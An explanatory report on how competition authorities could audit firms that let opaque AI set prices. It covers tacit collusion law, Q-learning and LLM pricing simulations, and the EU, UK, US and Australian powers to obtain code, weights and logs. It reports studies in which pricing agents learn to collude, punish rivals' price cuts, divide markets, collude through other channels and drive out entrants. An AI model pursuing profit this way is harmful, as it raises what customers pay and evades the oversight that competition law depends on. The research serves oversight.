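# Can competition authorities audit firms whose strategy is set by opaque AI?

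## What competition authorities investigate and how they prove it

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what firms may do to escape competition. It is enforced by public bodies called competition authorities, which include the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the European Commission's competition department (DG COMP) and, in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. They prove their cases largely from what people at firms wrote, said and intended. This is harder when a firm leaves its prices, or other parts of its competitive strategy, to an AI system. A pricing algorithm is software that recommends or sets prices, and it may follow fixed rules or learn from data. A system is opaque when the people who built or use it cannot reliably explain its individual decisions. If a firm uses such a system, no one there may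 know why a price went up. Whether an authority can still find out if the firm broke the law depends first on what the law forbids.

### The two main prohibitions

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty and Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 all prohibit anticompetitive agreements. Suppose all the petrol stations in a town raise their prices by the same amount on the same day. According to the FTC's guidance on price fixing, the cause may be innocent: crude oil became more expensive, and each owner can see the others' prices on their signs. The same increase may be a violation if the owners discussed it and agreed on a common plan, but the prices alone would not show whether they had. US courts can sentence people who knowingly fix prices to up to ten years in prison.

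An agreement need not be a contract. US law includes understandings that a court infers from conduct, and EU and UK law also forbid concerted practices, in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. An authority can prove plain price fixing without showing that it worked, and firms cannot defend it by arguing that their prices were reasonable. Less clear-cut arrangements get a fuller examination, in which US courts weigh harm against benefit under the rule of reason.

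The other prohibition applies to a single powerful firm. The offence is called monopolisation in the US (section 2 of the Sherman Act) and abuse of a dominant position in Europe (Article 102, and Chapter II in the UK). According to the FTC's consumer booklet *Competition Counts*, a firm may lawfully win a monopoly by selling a better product at a better price, but it may not keep rivals out by unreasonable means. The booklet's example is a small-town newspaper that refuses advertisements from businesses that also advertise on the local television station. A newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, did much the same to a local radio station. According to the Northern District of Ohio's *United States v. Lorain Journal Co* (1950), the newspaper monitored the station's programmes to learn who was advertising there, cancelled those merchants' contracts, and took them back only after they had stopped advertising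 on the radio.

A high price alone breaks neither prohibition in the United States. EU law allows cases against dominant firms for excessive prices, but authorities very rarely bring them.

### Why tacit collusion is generally lawful

Rivals can also keep prices high without talking. Suppose two petrol stations across the road from each other each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning $100. One cuts its margin to 8 cents and takes all of the other's customers for a day, which brings in $160. The next morning the rival matches the cut, the customers return, and both stations now earn $80 a day. After three days at that rate, the first station has lost its $60 gain, and each day after that it earns $20 less than if it had never cut its price. Owners who expect this leave their prices where they are.

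Economists call this tacit collusion, and lawyers tend to call it "conscious parallelism". Rivals keep prices high by reacting to one another, without any agreement or communication. This can lead to a supracompetitive price, which is one above the level that independent competition would produce. Speed matters because a firm whose rival matches its price cut within seconds, instead of overnight, never earns the $60 from the cut.

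Tacit collusion harms customers much as a cartel does, but it is generally lawful. The American appeals judge Richard Posner (2015) defended this rule in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*. He argued that if it were illegal for a seller to charge the same profitable price as its competitors, the safe course would be to charge cost plus a reasonable return and be ready to prove it, and courts would become something like utility regulators. He added that a ban might discourage entry, because a newcomer that charged the going price in a concentrated market would also be a tacit colluder.

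Louis Kaplow, the Harvard law professor Posner was answering, disagrees and wants the Sherman Act to cover tacit collusion. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that courts apply the agreement requirement to algorithms so formalistically that it no longer serves its economic purpose. Posner's objection seems weaker for software, since a court could at least tell a firm to change an instruction in its code. But for now, both US and EU law still distinguish tacit collusion from illegal coordination. The EU's Court of Justice allows firms to adapt intelligently to what their rivals do and are likely to do, and it accepts parallel prices as proof of a concerted practice only if no other explanation is plausible.

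Some powers do not depend on an agreement. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) points out that the CMA can open a market investigation and remedy coordination without showing that the firms reached any common understanding, tacit or explicit. In the United States, section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition, whether or not there is an agreement. But the FTC has lost when it tried to use section 5 without proving an agreement. Under one of those rulings (*Ethyl*), it would need to show either an agreement or oppressive conduct, such as the lack of any legitimate business reason or an anticompetitive purpose, which is again a fact about people.

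### The usual evidence, and the person behind it

To prove a cartel, investigators look for evidence that the firms communicated. They search e-mails and chat messages, collect notes of meetings, and interview staff and customers. They also encourage insiders to come forward. Leniency programmes cut or cancel the penalties of a firm that reports its own cartel, and the CMA offers individuals up to £250,000 for information. In the lysine cartel of the 1990s, an executive at one of the companies worked as an FBI informant and made up to 300 recordings. Dominance cases use similar evidence. Merchants in Lorain testified about the newspaper's policy and what its staff told them when they asked the reason for it.

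The text-messaging case shows how closely a court may read such evidence. Between 2005 and late 2008, the four big American mobile carriers raised the price of a single text message from 5 cents or less to 20 cents, in ten separate steps, while their costs were falling. Customers sued, and in 2010 the appeals court let the suit go ahead on circumstantial allegations that there were few sellers, that the carriers met at a trade association, and that they suddenly switched to uniform prices. After three years of collecting evidence, the customers' best exhibit was a pair of e-mails from a T-Mobile executive, Adrian Hurditch, to a colleague. In one, he called the latest increase "colusive" [sic].

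Posner asked what Hurditch had believed when he wrote it. In the earlier e-mail, Hurditch had mentioned the other carriers' increases and added "that doesn't mean we have to follow". He would hardly have written that if he had known of an agreement, because an agreement would have required T-Mobile to follow, or at least put it under great pressure to. There was also no sign that he had ever been in touch with anyone at a rival. The customers lost, and the e-mails helped the defence only because Hurditch had a view of why his company had raised its prices.

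All the ordinary kinds of evidence depend on what people at the firm knew. An e-mail is informative if its writer knew the firm's reasons, and a meeting note is informative if those reasons came up in the meeting. An interview helps only if the witness has something relevant to remember, and a firm can seek leniency only if someone there knows about the wrongdoing. Legally, what these people knew often matters more than their motives. In American criminal price-fixing cases, the government has to prove that an agreement existed and that the defendant knowingly joined it, and good intentions are no defence.

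### Four scenarios for software

*Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, a 2015 working paper by Ezrachi and Stucke, sets out four scenarios for what happens to this evidence when software sets prices. The CMA still used them in 2026. The paper starts from the observation that competition law views misconduct through a "human" prism, as a meeting of wills between people who act for companies.

| Scenario | What sets the price | Evidence of agreement | Evidence of intent |
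|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Software that carries out a deal between people | Strong | Plays a limited role |
| Hub and spoke | One algorithm that serves many competitors | Mixed | Helps to show purpose and likely effect |
| Predictable agent | Each firm's own software, which people designed to react to rivals in foreseeable ways | None | Can show motive and awareness |
| Autonomous machine | Each firm's own learning system, with a goal such as maximum profit | None | None |

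In the messenger scenario, people form an ordinary cartel and use software to carry it out. In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and had used repricing software to implement the agreement. Because people had made the agreement and emailed each other when the software seemed to malfunction, the CMA could prove the case in the usual way.

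In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors coordinate through a common third party, here the supplier of the algorithm. Each firm's contract with the supplier is undisputed, but the authority has to show that the contracts together amount to a scheme among the competitors themselves. To do that, it may need to examine the software's design as well as evidence of what the firms wanted from it. UK law can already be used against firms that pass confidential information to one another through a shared tool. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), a background note for competition officials, judged shared third-party pricing software to be the biggest threat among the kinds of algorithmic collusion. In later work, Ezrachi and Stucke reported broad agreement that the law can deal with both of these scenarios.

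With predictable agents, there is no agreement between firms. Each firm independently programs its software to follow price rises and respond immediately to price cuts, aware that rivals are probably doing the same. The firms behave like the two petrol stations, but react faster. Authorities can still prove what the designers intended. Ezrachi and Stucke cite a securities case from 2014, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised a trading firm, Athena, whose algorithm "Gravy" pushed closing share prices in the firm's favour. Its staff had written in internal e-mails about "owning the game". Ezrachi and Stucke add that other companies can learn from Athena and be more careful in their e-mails.

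When the machine is autonomous, authorities have no human evidence of collusion to find. People give the system a target and may even forbid it to fix prices, but it learns by trial and error a strategy that keeps prices high. Its designers may have known that this could happen, but they could not say when, for how long or how likely it was. Ezrachi and Stucke marked liability in such cases as "unclear". In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington went further and argued that such collusion does not violate section 1. Simulations have since produced prices above the competitive level with learning algorithms and with LLM agents, which are large language models given a goal and tools that plan and act with little human direction. But in 2023 the OECD knew of no enforcement case about autonomous tacit collusion, and the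 surveys it had gathered, from 2015 to 2021, suggested that only a small proportion of firms let software change prices automatically.

The line between the last two scenarios is blurry because it depends on what the designers foresaw. An authority may have to investigate the people involved to rule out that they were behind the prices. Even a fully autonomous system leaves some evidence of human involvement, because someone bought it, chose its target and looked at the profits, but no one can explain why it set a particular price.

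All four scenarios concern collusion, but most of the algorithm cases that the OECD counted in 2023 were about dominant platforms favouring their own products. The same gap in evidence can arise in those cases. A ranking system might learn to demote sellers who also trade on a rival platform. That would amount to the Lorain newspaper's policy, but nobody at the firm would have set it, so nobody could testify about it.

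### Four sources of opacity

People call a system a "black box" for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The simplest reason is secrecy. The firm knows how its system works, or could easily find out, and outsiders do not. The remedy is disclosure, because an authority that can compel the firm to hand over its code, data and documents can learn roughly as much about the system as the firm can.

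A firm that hands over every number in its deep learning model may still be unable to explain why the price of a hotel room rose on a given day. Deep learning uses layered networks of artificial neurons, and the training process itself selects which features of the data to rely on and how heavily to weight them. As the OECD explains, this makes it hard to know what drove a given output.

Even a simple system can become impossible to reconstruct if it keeps changing. A firm may retrain its system on fresh data every week, or the system may adjust itself after each sale. An investigator who receives a copy in December does not have the system that set prices in March unless somebody saved that version along with its inputs and settings.

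Interactions between pricing systems also complicate an investigation. A retailer's prices may come from one supplier's software, which runs on another company's model and responds to rivals' systems that the retailer has never seen. The OECD notes that an authority may be able to establish that prices rose across a market but still struggle to identify which algorithms, or which interactions between them, caused the rise. Examining an algorithm alone may reveal little unless someone has explicitly coded it to collude.

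All of this can happen with simple software. Two booksellers on Amazon once used formulas to price *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book. One seller's program kept its price just below the other's, while the other's program kept its price about 27% above the first seller's. Together, the two rules raised both prices by more than a quarter in every round, and the book peaked at $23,698,655.93. An auditor who saw only one seller's code would have found nothing odd in it.

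### What an audit has to establish

In this report, an audit is any structured examination of an AI system, its records or its effects to find out whether the firm using it complies with competition law. Reading code is one method among several, and in a messenger case the authority may hardly need it.

A cartel member who confesses can often tell investigators what the firms did, why they did it, what it earned them and who gave the orders. Without such a witness an audit has to answer these questions one at a time, and from different material. Suppose both petrol stations now use learning software and their margins have climbed:

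- What did the system do? The auditor needs the prices it set, minute by minute, with the information it had and the version that was running.
- Why did it do that? Perhaps wholesale costs rose. Perhaps the system held its price because, in its training, every cut had met an instant response. The price history alone may fit both explanations.
- With what effect? This calls for an estimate of what drivers would have paid under independent competition, a price that nobody ever observed.
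- Who is responsible? The candidates include the station owner who switched the software on, the supplier who chose its target and sold it to both stations, and the developer of the underlying model.

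## How an AI system can adopt a strategy that nobody at the firm chose

Suppose the owners of the two petrol stations gave their software one instruction, to earn as much as possible over time. The software could still learn to collude tacitly, without any concept of a rival or an agreement. Q-learning, one of the simplest learning methods, can do this with a table of numbers.

### How a Q-learning program sets prices

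Q-learning is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that have worked well. The *state* is the information the program uses to choose an action, for example the margins that both stations charged yesterday. The *action* is the margin it charges today, and the *reward* is the profit it makes. For each combination of a state and an action, the program stores an estimate, called a Q-value, of all the profit that will follow, with later profit counting for less. On most days it picks the action with the highest Q-value for the current state, but on the other days it picks at random, because it can only learn how profitable a margin is by trying it.

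At the end of the day it corrects one entry in the table:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q(s′)]

Here s is the state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α determines how much one day's experience changes the estimate, and the discount factor δ determines the value today of money earned tomorrow.

With α = 0.15, δ = 0.95 and the same daily profits as in the earlier petrol-station example, holding at 10 cents earns $100 a day, which is worth $2,000 in total. Suppose the table correctly values holding at $2,000 but values cutting to 8 cents at $2,100, because the rival used to respond slowly. The program therefore cuts, and earns $160 that day. The rival now matches every cut the next morning, so the best entry for the new state is only $1,600, the value of $80 a day from then on. The cut is therefore worth $160 + 0.95 × $1,600 = $1,680.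 The program moves its estimate 15% of the way there, from $2,100 to $2,037. After a second cut with the same result, the estimate falls to $1,983, below the $2,000 for holding at 10 cents.

Nobody told the program about price wars, and the rival's behaviour affected it only through the $1,600. The rival's program is learning too, so each is adapting to a strategy that keeps changing. There is no general proof that two such programs will settle on any stable strategy, so economists study them by simulation.

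### Two programs in a simulated market

The best-known simulation is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two programs set prices for competing sellers, whose similar products cost $1 to make. Under normal competition, each seller would charge about $1.47, the price at which neither could gain by changing its own price for one period. A monopolist that owned both would charge about $1.92. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, so its table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. At first the programs chose prices at random, and they did so less often over time. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

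The study measured the result as a profit gain, where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and how quickly experimentation faded, the average gain was between 70% and 90%, and it was 85% in the setting studied most closely.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period. From a starting price of $1.78, for example, it went down to about $1.54, however large the forced cut had been. The first program, now setting its own price again, also kept it low. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money for the program that made them. Economists call this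 pattern a reward-punishment scheme and use it to distinguish real collusion from prices that just happen to be high.

Two further tests support the same conclusion. Programs with no memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, made only modest gains. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future profits mattered little, the gain fell to 16%, and most of that could come from the coarse price grid. Adding sellers reduced the gain to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

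The researchers could read every number in both tables and work out what each program would do in any situation, but they still found the strategies hard to describe. Punishments varied "rather capriciously" with the size of the deviation, and the details differed from session to session. Averaging the strategies across sessions hid the pattern. An investigator with full access to a much larger system should expect at least as much difficulty describing its strategy.

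### Doubts about the simulations

With mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to learn, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulator before using it. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The programs then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Later findings on training in advance are mixed. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that Luo and colleagues (2026) reached high prices far sooner by starting from pre-trained strategies. Eschenbaum and colleagues (2022) found that programs trained outside the market in which they later operated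 did not price collusively.

Other economists question whether the programs collude at all. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) reviews several of their objections. Some researchers attribute the high prices to too little experimentation by the programs. Others have noticed that the programs "punish" a rival for raising its price just as they do for cutting it, which would be an odd way to enforce high prices. More advanced algorithms can earn more than Q-learning without colluding. In some simulations, programs with no memory have also reached high prices through learning errors, without any threat of punishment. Customers pay too much with or without such a threat, but an auditor who looked only for punishment strategies would miss high prices caused by learning errors.

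Conjeaud and colleagues tested another assumption of most earlier simulations, that both sellers change their prices at the same moment or take turns. Real sellers reprice when stock runs low or when a scheduled update comes round. The researchers let each program update at random times and varied the probability that both updated together. When updates were mostly independent, programs stopped colluding if they had no memory or received only the rival's average price since their own last update. Programs with access to the rival's current price kept colluding almost regardless of timing. An online shop can get current prices by scraping its competitors' websites, so the objection that earlier simulations used unrealistic timing is weakest for the markets where automated pricing is easiest.

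### Language models as pricing agents

A large language model needs no training period in the market because it has already been trained on text such as books, business advice and economics papers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put LLM agents in the same two-seller market. In each period, an agent received its cost, a ceiling price, up to 100 periods of history and its own earlier notes. It then wrote its reasoning, new notes and a price. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and their instructions did not mention that the competitor was also software.

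The instructions made long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY" and came in two main versions. The first told the agent to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The researchers ran GPT-4 for 300 periods, 21 times with each version. Prices were above the competitive $1.47 under both versions. They averaged about $1.69 under the second and were much higher under the first, where some exceeded the monopoly level and total profits were close to a monopolist's.

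A careful manager who was not thinking about competition law could have written either version. Agents given the first version could also state, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so the second version did not supply a missing fact. A third version included an instruction to prefer earlier profit to later profit. In theory that should weaken collusion, because the gain from a price cut comes before the punishment, but the average price hardly changed ($1.685 against $1.689). A firm that edits its prompt as a precaution may therefore leave prices unchanged or move them in a direction it did not expect.

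Newer models behave similarly, though results vary. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues reran the first version with GPT-5.2 and got an average price of $1.79. Profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, roughly half the gain of the Q-learning programs. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% exceeded the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average was below the competitive price. The same instruction can therefore give different results when a supplier switches to another model, which a firm might not notice.

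There is less evidence on why the agents keep prices high than there is for Q-learning. Some of the notes they wrote warned against price wars. When the researchers went back to an earlier point in a run and inserted such a warning, the next price rose by about 4 cents on average. This shows that the text affects the price, but not whether an investigator can rely on an agent's written reasoning. The agents also followed each other's prices, but only loosely. With the first prompt, a 10-cent cut by one seller was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period, far milder than the punishments in the Q-learning experiment.

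Real agents may also be able to communicate. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs (2026) in which LLM agents colluded through other channels available to them. Such collusion would look much like an ordinary cartel, except that no person would take part.

### More sellers and more variety

In most of these experiments the sellers were identical, which real competitors seldom are. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied one feature at a time and tested each combination ten times, using a DeepSeek-R1 model small enough for a firm to run itself. Two identical agents instructed to value future profit settled at $1.80, 22% above the competitive price.

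Differences between the sellers usually lowered that figure. It fell to 10% when one agent's instructions gave no weight to the future, and to 7% when one agent had no access to its rival's past prices. An LLM agent and a Q-learning program did not settle on a stable price within 1,000 periods and ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Differences in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different versions of their prompts.

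Adding sellers had a less clear effect. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five, and they conclude that larger numbers break up collusion. But they measure all of these against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the demand formula they give, the competitive price falls as sellers enter, and recalculating it for each market gives a different picture:

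| Identical agents | Average price | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| Three | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| Four | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| Five | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

The three agents charged exactly what a monopolist owning all three products would charge. The five agents never reached a stable price. The $1.51 is the average of the lowest prices on offer at the end, and it was still well above the competitive level. Having more competitors does seem to help, but less than the original percentages suggest, and variety among them looks like the better protection. Firms that buy from the same supplier give up some of that variety.

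### Driving rivals out and dividing markets

Collusion is only one of the strategies that a system might find. A dominant firm can also break the law by predation, which means temporarily accepting lower profits to drive a competitor out or keep one from entering. *The Role of Information and Algorithms in Digital Markets* (Parekh, 2025) reports experiments on predation that Parekh designed with Arina Nikandrova. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to play both an established firm and a series of possible entrants. The established firm chose how much to produce, and the entrants decided whether to compete with it. The established firm could produce a lot, which pushes the market price down and can make entry unprofitable, or it could accommodate the entrant by producing less and sharing the market.

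The researchers varied how similar the products were and how strong the threat of entry was. The main experiments had ten runs of 300 periods. The agents learned to exclude rivals and tended to choose aggressive output levels even where theory also allowed a more peaceful outcome, but they were not especially good at maximising profit. This complicates the usual account of predation, in which a firm gives up money now because it expects to earn it back later. An agent might drive out a competitor without a sound plan to profit from it. The CMA cited this research in 2026 as an example of a new risk that agencies should monitor.

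LLM agents can also divide a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several commodities each came to dominate particular ones without being told to collude. A firm might delegate even broader choices. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a formal model in which AI agents pick whole business models from a large catalogue and learn from the results. Markets settle into a stable pattern in which each agent is good at predicting the results of the choices it actually makes. This model is theoretical, and the evidence on exclusion and market division comes from a handful of simulations, so both are less well established than the findings on price.

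### Evidence from real markets

In the main field study, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) examined how margins at German petrol stations changed after stations began to use pricing algorithms. According to Keppo and colleagues' summary, margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the algorithms. If the software merely helped a station to predict demand, a lone adopter should benefit too. The pattern fits softer competition between algorithms better, although it does not show how this came about. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so outsiders cannot easily tell a program that learned to punish price cuts from one that someone configured to match them.

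Musolff (2022) found that algorithmic pricing facilitates tacit collusion in online retail. The CMA cites the German study and Musolff's work as the real-world evidence behind its concern, but says the field has reached no overall consensus. Neither study concerns LLM agents. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms started using these agents for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

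Rules on when prices may change also seem to matter in real markets. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. The scheme was meant to help drivers compare prices, but most academic studies have linked it to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany publishes petrol prices without synchronising price changes, and researchers have found that this helped competition. Conjeaud and colleagues see the contrast as consistent with their simulations, but it is only suggestive because the two markets differ in many other ways and people set many of the prices.

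### How much firms hand over

A strategy that the software develops itself can affect customers only if the firm lets the software act on it, or approves its suggestions without much thought. Practice varies widely. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) cites a large e-commerce company where algorithms set prices by default and staff step in only to overrule them, and hotels where the software recommends room prices to a manager. Among companies that sell repricing software to online merchants, 27% report that their algorithms are self-learning, but this does not show how many merchants use the self-learning versions or leave them unsupervised.

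Generative AI has entered pricing more recently. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among its users. Delta has said that it uses the technology for some of its domestic fares. In a small retail trial called Project Vend, Anthropic gave its model Claude authority to set prices. Jobs data suggest that AI pricing in general is spreading. In research that Fish and colleagues cite, its share of all pricing jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010. But a job advertisement does not show who has the final say over a price. In March 2026 the CMA wrote that the current reality of agentic AI "may be modest", but noted that businesses were investing heavily. The evidence so far suggests that full delegation exists and is probably growing, but it is not enough for a firm estimate of how common it is.

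People can also undo what an algorithm has learned. Normann and colleagues recruited 300 participants to act as firms and offered two-thirds of them a Q-learning algorithm that had learned to charge the monopoly price when it played against itself. Between 45% and 86% adopted it, depending on the round and the terms, and adoption was higher when participants could override its prices. By the last of five rounds, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it. Participants had overridden its recommendations or undercut rivals who were using it, and many then gave it up. Human control can therefore restore competition, but this market had only two sellers and six possible prices. A manager responsible for 50,000 products cannot watch each price as closely.

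### What a manager could tell an investigator

Suppose an authority interviews the manager of a hotel chain that uses an LLM agent to set prices. She could truthfully say that the agent's goal was to maximise long-run profit, and hand over the prompt. She would know, or could find out, which data the agent received, including whether it saw competitors' current prices. She could name the supplier and perhaps the underlying model. She might add that she had asked the system whether it would collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT that question in 2024, it answered that it would not.

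The investigator could use such answers to establish whether the conditions that favoured high prices in the experiments were present, such as identical software and a clear view of rivals' prices. The answers may not satisfy the authority, however. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said, "'The model did it' is not compliance". But if the investigator asked why a double room in Leeds went from £94 to £118 on a particular Tuesday, the manager could only say that the agent had set the price and that she did not know why.

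## What authorities can make a firm hand over

If the hotel manager truthfully says that she does not know why the agent raised a price, she has met her duty to answer. The authority can still ask for the software's code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the logs of its past decisions, or a working copy for investigators to test. A supplier in another country may hold some of these. Legislators wrote most of the relevant powers with paper files and human witnesses in mind, so an authority's access to each item often depends on whether general words like "records" and "information" cover it.

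### The European Union

The European Commission investigates cartels and abuses of dominance under *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (Council of the European Union, 2002), or Regulation 1/2003. It routinely uses requests for information, which are formal demands for documents, data or answers. Article 18 allows it to ask companies, including software suppliers and customers it does not suspect of wrongdoing, for all necessary information. A company may decline a simple request but must answer one the Commission makes by formal decision. Under Article 19, the Commission can interview only people who consent.

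The regulation also sets the penalties (EUR-Lex, 2009). The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal decision, and can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that the company holds out. For a hotel group with a turnover of €3.65 billion, that means up to €36.5 million, plus up to €500,000 a day. The fine for collusion can reach 10% of turnover, or €365 million. A group that expected its logs to prove collusion might therefore prefer to lose them and pay the smaller fine, although the Commission can treat obstruction as an aggravating factor when it sets the fine for collusion.

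In a surprise inspection, officials can enter a company's premises, copy business records "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored" and ask staff to explain facts and documents. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2021, revised March 2024), inspectors may search cloud services and servers, recover deleted data and make forensic copies. Staff may have to arrange administrator access for them or run specific commands. If the search takes too long, the inspectors can take a copy to Brussels in a sealed envelope and finish there.

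Code, weights and decision logs are all electronic business records, so inspectors should be able to copy them, although the note does not mention AI. (The "log files" in the note are records of how the company's staff carried out the inspectors' requests, not an AI's decision logs.) At the end of the inspection, the inspectors wipe their own storage media and keep only what they have selected for the case file. If they took the weights without the settings, they might never get the model to run. The note lets them collect an item in its "technical entirety", such as an e-mail with all its attachments, and they would need to collect a model in the same way.

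The Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law for very large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", is more explicit. Article 21 lets the Commission require access to data, algorithms and information about testing, and ask for explanations of them. If a gatekeeper had tried a new ranking system on a sample of shoppers before launch, the Commission could ask for the results. But "information about testing" most naturally means tests the company has already run, rather than new ones the Commission would like to see. The Commission can also bring outside experts to an inspection. It may use what it collects only to enforce this Act, so it could not simply use a gatekeeper's algorithm in a cartel case. A hotel chain would normally fall outside the Act's obligations.

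### The United Kingdom

In cartel and dominance cases, the Competition Act 1998 lets the CMA require anyone to produce relevant documents or information once it has reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. The CMA can also compel individuals to answer questions, which the Commission cannot do outside an inspection. The Act defines "document" to include information recorded in any form, and "information" to include estimates and forecasts. The CMA could therefore probably ask the hotel chain to estimate what it would have charged without data on competitors' prices, even if nobody at the chain had ever worked that out.

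The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains the strongest power in any of the four jurisdictions. Section 69 lets the CMA order a firm to generate information, keep records it would not otherwise keep, vary its usual conduct, and perform a specified demonstration or test. For example, the CMA could have a search engine rank the same hotels with and without a particular signal and report the difference. It can also have a "skilled person" write a technical report at the firm's expense.

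The CMA can use these powers only for the Act's digital markets regime, which covers firms with "strategic market status". It made the first designations, of Google and Apple, in October 2025. Lawmakers evidently thought the power to order a test workable, but in a cartel investigation of ordinary hotels the CMA would have to rely on the 1998 Act, which does not expressly grant that power.

### The United States and Australia

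American authorities use civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas but do not require a lawsuit. The FTC and the Justice Department can each send them to anyone who may have relevant material, and can ask for documents, written answers and sworn testimony. In November 2023 the FTC approved a general resolution that makes it easier for its staff to issue such demands in investigations of AI products. In criminal cartel investigations, the Justice Department uses grand jury subpoenas and search warrants instead.

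None of these tools clearly entitles an American authority to access a live system. Its position is stronger once it sues, because the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let each side ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's electronically stored information. The authority may therefore have to sue before it can test the system to find out whether it has a case.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC study a company or an industry by ordering companies to file special reports about their business and practices, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In 2024 it used this power to ask eight companies about tools that tailor prices to individual customers. Such a study can show which data pricing tools use and who buys them. But the FTC mainly gets the company's own account of its system, which will be poor if the company does not understand the system.

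The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can demand information, documents and testimony under section 155 of the Competition and Consumer Act 2010. It can also get search warrants that cover computers. Feiglin (2021) proposed giving the ACCC direct access to firms' algorithms so that it could audit them. Investigators could then look for evidence themselves, instead of having to know what to request in a notice and relying on the firm to decide which files match the description.

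Most of these statutes do not name the parts of an AI system, so several answers in the table depend on reading general terms in ways that courts have not yet confirmed.

| Power | Code | Model weights | Logs | Running copy | Supplier outside the jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Regulation 1/2003 | Yes | Probably | If they exist | Can copy the files; unclear whether it can order a test | Can ask, but enforcement is hard without an EU presence |
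| EU: Digital Markets Act | Yes, expressly | Probably | If they exist; can order gatekeepers to retain documents | Probably, as access to the algorithm | As above |
| UK: Competition Act 1998 | Yes | Probably | If they exist | Unclear | Yes, if under investigation or connected with the UK |
| UK: 2024 Act, digital markets regime | Yes | Probably | Yes, and can order new ones | Yes, through a demonstration or test | Yes, with a UK connection |
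| US: civil investigative demands | Yes | Probably | If they exist | Unclear before a lawsuit | If US courts have jurisdiction over it |
| US: section 6(b) | Mainly a report about it | Mainly a report about them | Mainly a report about them | No | If US courts have jurisdiction over it |
| Australia: section 155 | Yes | Probably | If they exist | Unclear | Doubtful without an Australian presence |

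Authorities can easily obtain a firm's code, and have done so in past cases. For an LLM agent, though, code is the least useful evidence, since it may be a few hundred lines that send a prompt to someone else's model.

### When no explanation or log exists

A firm can hand over only what it has or can find out. This limit is explicit in Australian law, where a person has to comply with a section 155 notice only as far as they can. Elsewhere it follows from what the authority can punish. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, but it may not be able to fine one that truthfully answers that nobody there knows.

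The company does have to put work into its answer. When the Commission demanded detailed pricing data from the chipmaker Qualcomm, the company objected that the work was disproportionate and that the Commission was making it build the case against itself. Qualcomm lost in the EU's General Court in 2019 and again in the Court of Justice in 2021. By the same logic, the Commission could probably make the hotel chain match every room price to the prompt, the model version and the competitor prices behind it, if those records exist.

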